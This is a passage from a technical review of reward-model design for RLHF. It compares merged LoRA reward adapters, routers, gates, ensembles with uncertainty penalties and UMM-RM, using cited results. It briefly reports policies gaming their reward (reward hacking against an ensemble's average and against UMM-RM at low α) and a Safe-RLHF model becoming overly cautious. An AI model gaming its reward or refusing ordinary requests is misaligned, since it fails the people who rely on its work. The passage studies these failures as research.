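Pooling all the labels to train one reward model has a different problem. If 70% of labellers prefer an exact dose, the reward model learns to score that answer higher, and a policy that maximises this reward gives everyone an exact dose, including the 30% who didn't want one. Liu and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that combining people's preferences implicitly in this way can lead to undesirable outcomes. Standard tests may miss the harm because, as Bose and colleagues warn, automatic evaluators trained on a single ranking undervalue minority preferences.

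Merging makes the choice of how to weight each group's preferences explicit. Equal coefficients give two groups similar influence even if one has nine times as many members, and the developer can change them. But someone still has to decide how much each group's preferences should count, and they can't do that by measuring accuracy.

One reply to the objection is to give each person different weights, as LoRe and Bayesian Pairwise Merging do, or different adapters, as CoPL does with a gate that depends on the user, instead of seeking a single compromise. This works when people can receive different answers, but it doesn't help with a decision that applies to everyone, such as whether a public chatbot may give doses.

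Another option is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Chakraborty and colleagues. If both groups scored the vague range 4 instead of 6, a weighted sum with equal weights would choose a dose or a referral and leave one group with a score of 1. The max-min rule would choose the vague range and give both groups 4. This rule avoids sacrificing one group, but it can still produce a mediocre compromise, and a group that scores everything low can dominate the decision.

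A developer can also treat one objective as a limit. Safe-RLHF, for example, maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a threshold. Liang and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, warn that it can make a model overly cautious. On Mistral-7B, it had the lowest helpfulness score of the five methods tested. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of preferences instead of a single score. A developer could take a wide distribution as a sign that people disagree about an answer, and have the chatbot ask what the user wants before choosing.

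The max-min rule and the harm limit both need a separate score for each group or objective while the policy is being trained, and a merged reward adapter outputs only one. Reward merging is therefore better suited to objectives that mostly agree. When objectives conflict, keeping the adapters separate requires extra forward passes but lets the developer see each disagreement and choose a rule for resolving it.

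## Choosing adapters for each input instead of merging them

A merge sets the weight of each adapter before any input arrives. The alternative is to keep the adapters separate and decide which to use for each input. A router picks one adapter, a score ensemble runs all of them, and a gate mixes adapters inside the network using weights that depend on the input or the user. The table compares these designs for k adapters.

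| Design | Held in memory | Passes per answer | Input from two domains | Input from no specialist's domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | One model | 1 | Both specialists contribute, usually weakened | The specialists' changes still affect the score |
| Router | Base model, k adapters and router | 1, plus the router's | Only one specialist contributes | A specialist scores it anyway, unless the router can choose the general model |
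| Gate | Base model, k adapters and gate | 1, slightly slower | Several specialists can contribute | The gate still mixes in specialists |
| Score ensemble | Base model and k adapters | k | Each specialist gives its own score | Disagreement between the scores can serve as a warning |

Memory use is rarely the deciding factor between choosing adapters for each input and merging them. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) loaded 260 text-generating adapters alongside LLaMA-3.1-8B. The adapters took up 6.8 GB in total, about 22% of the base model's 30.6 GB.

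### Routers for small reward models

In 2024, Namgoong and colleagues built three kinds of reward model around routers, using small DeBERTa encoders and preference data from five domains:

- **MoRE** has its router inside a single model. The router sends the encoder's features to two of several expert layers, and a final layer turns their weighted sum into a score. All the domains' data train it together, so it is a form of joint training.
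- **RODOS** has a complete reward model for each domain and a separate router that chooses one of them for each prompt.
- **ARLISS** replaces the complete models with LoRA adapters on one shared encoder. The router is also an adapter, so the encoder runs once to choose the domain and again to score the answer.

| Model | Weights, millions | Average accuracy | Training time, one pass | Scoring time per input |
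|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, larger encoder | 435 | 69.7% | 17,392 s | 0.08 s |
| Single model with LoRA | 187 | 69.1% | – | – |
| MoRE | 207 | 69.6% | 5,010 s | 0.04 s |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 70.0% | 7,355 s | 0.08 s |
| ARLISS | 197 | 69.8% | 7,067 s | 0.19 s |

The differences in accuracy are all smaller than the 2 points that Namgoong and colleagues treat as meaningful. The fairest test of routing is to compare ARLISS with the single LoRA model, since both adapt the same encoder in the same way, and ARLISS leads by 0.6 points. Two of the five datasets can't show a difference, because every model scored about 50% on one and almost 100% on the other. On the remaining three, the lead averages 1.0 point, and most of it comes from a single dataset. The first model's long training time is also weak evidence about routing, because that model was larger and trained in smaller batches.

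ARLISS took more than twice as long as RODOS to score an input because it had to switch adapters. Its router also accounted for a third of the training time. Adding a domain means retraining the router, which took 2,328 seconds, more than ten times as long as training the smallest domain's adapter. A merge has no router to retrain, although its coefficients may need adjusting.

These routers learn which domain a prompt belongs to, but a developer needs to know which reward model will rank the answers correctly. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) trains a router to predict this. Wu and Lu run every candidate reward model on labelled pairs and record which ones agree with the label. From the cases where one model is right and another is wrong, the router learns to rate the right one higher. While the policy trains, the router keeps an estimate of each reward model's value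 and of how uncertain that value is. For each pair, it draws a random value for every reward model from these estimates and uses the model with the highest draw, so it occasionally tries models whose value is uncertain.

Wu and Lu report that their method produced better policies than the best single reward model, an ensemble, or an earlier router that chose one reward model per batch of prompts. Their candidates were whole reward models, but the same training would work for adapters.

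The router reads the prompt and both answers, then sends the pair to one reward model. Routing each answer separately would be a mistake because the two could go to adapters with different zero points, whose scores can't be compared.

### The cost of a wrong choice

A router's mistakes matter more if the wrong adapter does worse than no adapter. *LoRA on the Go* tests three text-generating adapters, each on all three tasks. The first two rows show accuracy, and the last shows word overlap with a reference text.

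| Task | Base model | Mathematics adapter | Medical adapter | Story-writing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.1 | 0.6 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |

The researchers write that mismatched adapters often fall below the base model, but in their table this happened in two of six cases, both in mathematics. The larger loss came from missing the right adapter's gain, which was more than 60 points in medicine. That gap probably overstates the risk for a reward model. An accuracy of 0.5% on a multiple-choice test is far below guessing, which suggests that the models failed to answer in the expected format, and a reward model can't fail that way.

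A short calculation shows how accurate a router has to be to beat a merge. If it picks the right specialist with probability p, and its mistakes are unrelated to how hard a pair is, its expected accuracy is

p × Acc(specialist) + (1 − p) × Acc(wrong adapter)

This exceeds the merged model's accuracy when

p > [Acc(merged) − Acc(wrong adapter)] / [Acc(specialist) − Acc(wrong adapter)]

Suppose the medical specialist scores 80% on medical pairs, the merged model 77% and the general model 70%. If a wrong adapter also scores 70%, the router must choose correctly more than 70% of the time to beat the merged model. This threshold equals the share of the specialist's gain that the merged model keeps, since both are (77 − 70)/(80 − 70). If a wrong adapter scores only 66%, the threshold rises to 79%. Routing is therefore easy to justify when a merge keeps half of the specialists' gains, but hard when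 it keeps 95%.

### Mixing adapters inside the network

*LoRA on the Go* also proposes a gate that needs no training. It runs the input through the model with every adapter attached, then measures the size of each adapter's output in the last transformer block. It keeps the 20 adapters with the largest outputs and mixes them in proportion to those outputs' sizes. This mixture clearly beat the single highest-ranked adapter on three of five groups of tasks and matched it on a fourth. On the fifth, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, the single adapter scored higher, 43.3 to 38.3.

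The method suits text generators better than reward models. Each adapter adds about 0.005 seconds to the first pass, which takes 0.06 seconds without adapters. With 260 adapters the delay is 1.3 seconds, which a generator can spread over a long answer. A reward model produces only one number per answer, so it would have the full delay every time, although with six adapters that would be only half the time of a normal pass. The size of an adapter's output measures its influence rather than its accuracy, so a reward adapter with wide margins might produce large outputs even on subjects it wasn't trained on.

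Gates can also dilute adapters, as merges do. If a gate gives an adapter a weight of 0.6, it applies only 60% of an update that was trained to work at full strength. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing exactly one text-generating adapter for each token and applying it in full. The adapters stay frozen, while the router and a small extra adapter train on at most 1,000 examples per dataset. Choosing the highest-rated adapter provides no gradient, so training uses the hard choice to compute the output and the router's soft probabilities to compute the gradient.

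Token-level routing could let a medical adapter process a sentence about doses and a coding adapter process the program that follows. No one has tested whether a scoring head could use features from such a mixture of adapters.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, do use a gate inside a reward model, but theirs depends on the user and not the prompt. Each adapted layer has one LoRA adapter that everyone shares and eight further adapters, the experts. The weight update for user u is

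ΔW_u = A_sB_s + wᵢAᵢBᵢ

where A_sB_s is the shared adapter, i is the expert that the gate selects for this user and wᵢ is the gate's weight on it. The experts and the gate train together, so a weight below 1 doesn't cause the mismatch that Molavi and colleagues describe. For any one user the update is constant, so a developer could add it to the base weights and serve that user with an ordinary merged model.

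The gate's input is a list of numbers representing the user's tastes. Choi and colleagues compute it with a graph neural network that links users to the answers they preferred or rejected, so each user's list can draw on other users' choices even if they never judged the same pair of answers. A new user gets a weighted average of similar users' lists, without further training.

In the main test, 10,000 simulated users belonged to four groups that valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. Each user supplied 16 comparisons. With Gemma-2b, CoPL predicted their choices on new pairs with 62.6% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for a single reward model shared by all users. For 100 new users, the figures were 61.6% and 55.7%.

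Most of this gain came from the user representations, not the experts. Replacing the graph-based representations with ones learned separately for each user lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 56.8%. Replacing the experts with a single adapter that receives the user's representation as an extra input token lowered it only to 62.3%. One adapter can apparently serve several groups if the input indicates whose preferences to predict.

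In a version with two groups, the single reward model for everyone was 61.8% accurate overall. It scored 74.5% on pairs where the groups agreed but 49.9%, about chance, on pairs where they disagreed.

### Ensembles of reward adapters and what their disagreement reveals

Running every adapter takes the most compute but keeps the most information. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five reward adapters together on one frozen base, with a Bradley-Terry loss on their average score. They use the standard deviation u of the five scores as a measure of uncertainty and subtract it from the reward:

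reward = r̄ − β(u − ū)

Here r̄ is the average score, ū is the average uncertainty on earlier answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. If all five adapters score an answer 2, u is 0. If they score a second answer 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is still 2 but u is 1.41, so with β = 1 the second answer's reward is 1.41 lower. A merged model that closely matches the ensemble's average would score both answers about 2, so its scores would not show that the adapters disagreed about the second.

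The penalty only works if the adapters' scores differ on inputs where those scores are unreliable. Adapters trained on the same base model tend to give similar scores, so Zhai and colleagues add a diversity term to the training objective. They stack the adapters' A matrices and maximise the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two rank-1 adapters, this ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so maximising it encourages adapters to respond to different input directions.

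On preferences about helpfulness, a fully fine-tuned Llama2-7B reward model reached 68.5% accuracy, a plain ensemble of adapters 71.0% and the diverse ensemble 72.0%. With a much smaller model on summaries, both ensembles were 0.3 points ahead of full fine-tuning. The penalty mattered more than these gains in accuracy. According to a larger reward model, policies trained on summaries still learned to exploit the diverse ensemble's average score unless the penalty was applied. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unusual answers.

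Their adapters all learned from the same preferences, so disagreement was a sign of uncertainty. Adapters from different domains can also disagree because a coding adapter gives a medical answer a meaningless score, or because the two domains have different standards. Subtracting the disagreement would then penalise many good specialist answers. If the reward scales differ, the standard deviation would also mostly reflect the adapter with the widest scale.

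Averaging scores has a similar weakness, as *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows with separate language models that check answers. On difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, picking the answer with the highest average score from seven checkers was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random pick and 53.5% for the best single checker. Averaging helped on olympiad mathematics, where nine checkers of similar strength made nearly independent errors. Their average was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best single checker. Domain specialists are unequal by design, so a plain average of their scores is more like the Humanity's Last Exam case than the olympiad one.

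FUSE estimates how much to trust each checker without any labels. Suppose three checkers score each answer +1 or −1, half of the answers are correct, and the checkers' errors are independent. The covariance between checkers 1 and 2 is then u₁u₂, where each u is twice the checker's accuracy minus 1. Covariances of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 give u₁² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so u₁ = 0.8 and the first checker is 90% accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, weights based on such estimates raised accuracy to 54.3%. Reward adapters on the same base model probably share many errors, which would make the estimates less reliable. FUSE transforms the scores to reduce this problem, but nobody seems to have tested it on adapters.

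### Splitting a reward model into experts and merging them again

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get the benefit of several experts during training and the speed of a single model afterwards. They fine-tune full weights instead of LoRA adapters, in three steps:

1. **Split.** Make eight copies of each feed-forward layer they split in a language model. One copy is the shared expert and the other seven are routed experts.
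2. **Train.** Train the enlarged model on preference pairs. The shared expert processes every token and has a fixed weight of α = 0.75. A router picks two, four or six of the others for each token, and they divide the remaining 0.25.
3. **Merge.** Average the eight copies back into one layer, again with 0.75 on the shared expert. The other seven weights start equal, at about 0.036 each, and Fu and Xue tune them on 1,000 preference pairs with everything else frozen.

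The shared expert is meant to learn preferences that hold for all instructions, so that the merge has a stable core. The tuned weights may contribute little, because tuning lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With an optimiser such as Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, the seven weights would end within about 4% of one another. Fu and Xue report no comparison with equal weights.

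They tested the result by training policies from TinyLlama-1.1B for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With an ordinary reward model, the score from a larger LLaMA2-13B reward model rose early and then collapsed, which indicates reward hacking. With UMM-RM, the score peaked higher and fell less afterward. The next table shows how GPT-4.1 nano judged answers from policies trained with the six-expert version against those from other policies.

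| Opponent trained with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| No reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Ensemble of four: mean score | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble of four: lowest score | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble of four: mean with a penalty for disagreement | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The four-expert version won 11.8% of comparisons with the mean-score ensemble and lost 17.1%, so the advantage over ensembles depends on the settings. With α at 0.1, the policy exploited the reward model, and an α of 0.9 gave the lowest final score of the four values tested.

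Merging also had a drawback with six experts. The larger reward model's score peaked higher with the merged model but then declined, whereas with the unmerged model it generally kept rising throughout training. With four experts, the merged model was more stable than the unmerged one. The merged model was also much faster, taking 382 milliseconds per batch, the same as an ordinary reward model, compared with 914 for the unmerged experts and 1,544 for the ensemble.

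All of these reward models were weak. With TinyLlama, the six-expert version scored between 57.6% and 60.8% on three preference tests, where guessing gives 50%. Its experts also started as identical copies and trained together on the same data, which makes them far easier to merge than adapters trained separately, for example by a hospital and a bank.

### One medical question scored three ways

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and mentions that they have already taken twice that amount today. A developer has a medical adapter, which rewards accurate and complete information, and a safety adapter, which rewards a suitable response to danger. The scores in this example are invented and are on the same scale.

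| Answer | Medical adapter | Safety adapter | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct dose and a full explanation, no warning | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B: correct dose and advice to get urgent help | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| C: advice to get urgent help, nothing about the dose | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If the router classifies the question as medical, it uses the medical adapter and picks A, which ignores the overdose. If it classifies the question as a safety issue, it uses the safety adapter and picks C. It misses B in both cases, even though both domains are relevant.

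The ensemble picks B, with or without a penalty for disagreement. A merge that scores answers by a weighted sum of the two rewards also picks B if the effective weight on the medical adapter is between about 0.08 and 0.83. If interference has weakened the safety adapter so much that the medical adapter's effective weight is 0.9, the merge scores A at 1.6 and B at 1.36, so it picks A.

Now suppose the language model never wrote B. The equal-weight merge scores C 0.1 higher than A, and its scores don't indicate a problem. The ensemble shows that the adapters' scores for each answer differ widely, so the developer could have the language model write more answers or refer the question to a person.

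### Which design suits which conditions

A router works best when domains are easy to tell apart and few requests span two of them. Sometimes it needs no training. For example, if a hospital's requests arrive through its own software, the developer can select the medical adapter based on their source. A router should also be able to choose the general model, so that a request for a poem doesn't go to a medical adapter.

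A gate makes sense when the right balance depends on something stable and known, such as the user, and when the developer can train the gate and adapters together on pooled data.

**An ensemble** is worth its extra passes when mistakes are expensive, requests often cross domains and there are only a few adapters.

**Merging** suits closely related specialists and tasks with many answers to score, such as reinforcement learning. It takes less compute, and the comparisons with ensembles in WARM and Altair-Nidhogg suggest that it is not always less accurate.

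A developer can also use a merged model to shortlist answers for an ensemble. With four adapters and 100 candidate answers, a full ensemble takes 400 passes. Scoring all 100 with the merged model and only the best five with the separate adapters takes 120. This saves most of the compute and recovers the disagreement between adapters on the answers most likely to be chosen, but it misses any good answer that the merged model ranks sixth or lower.
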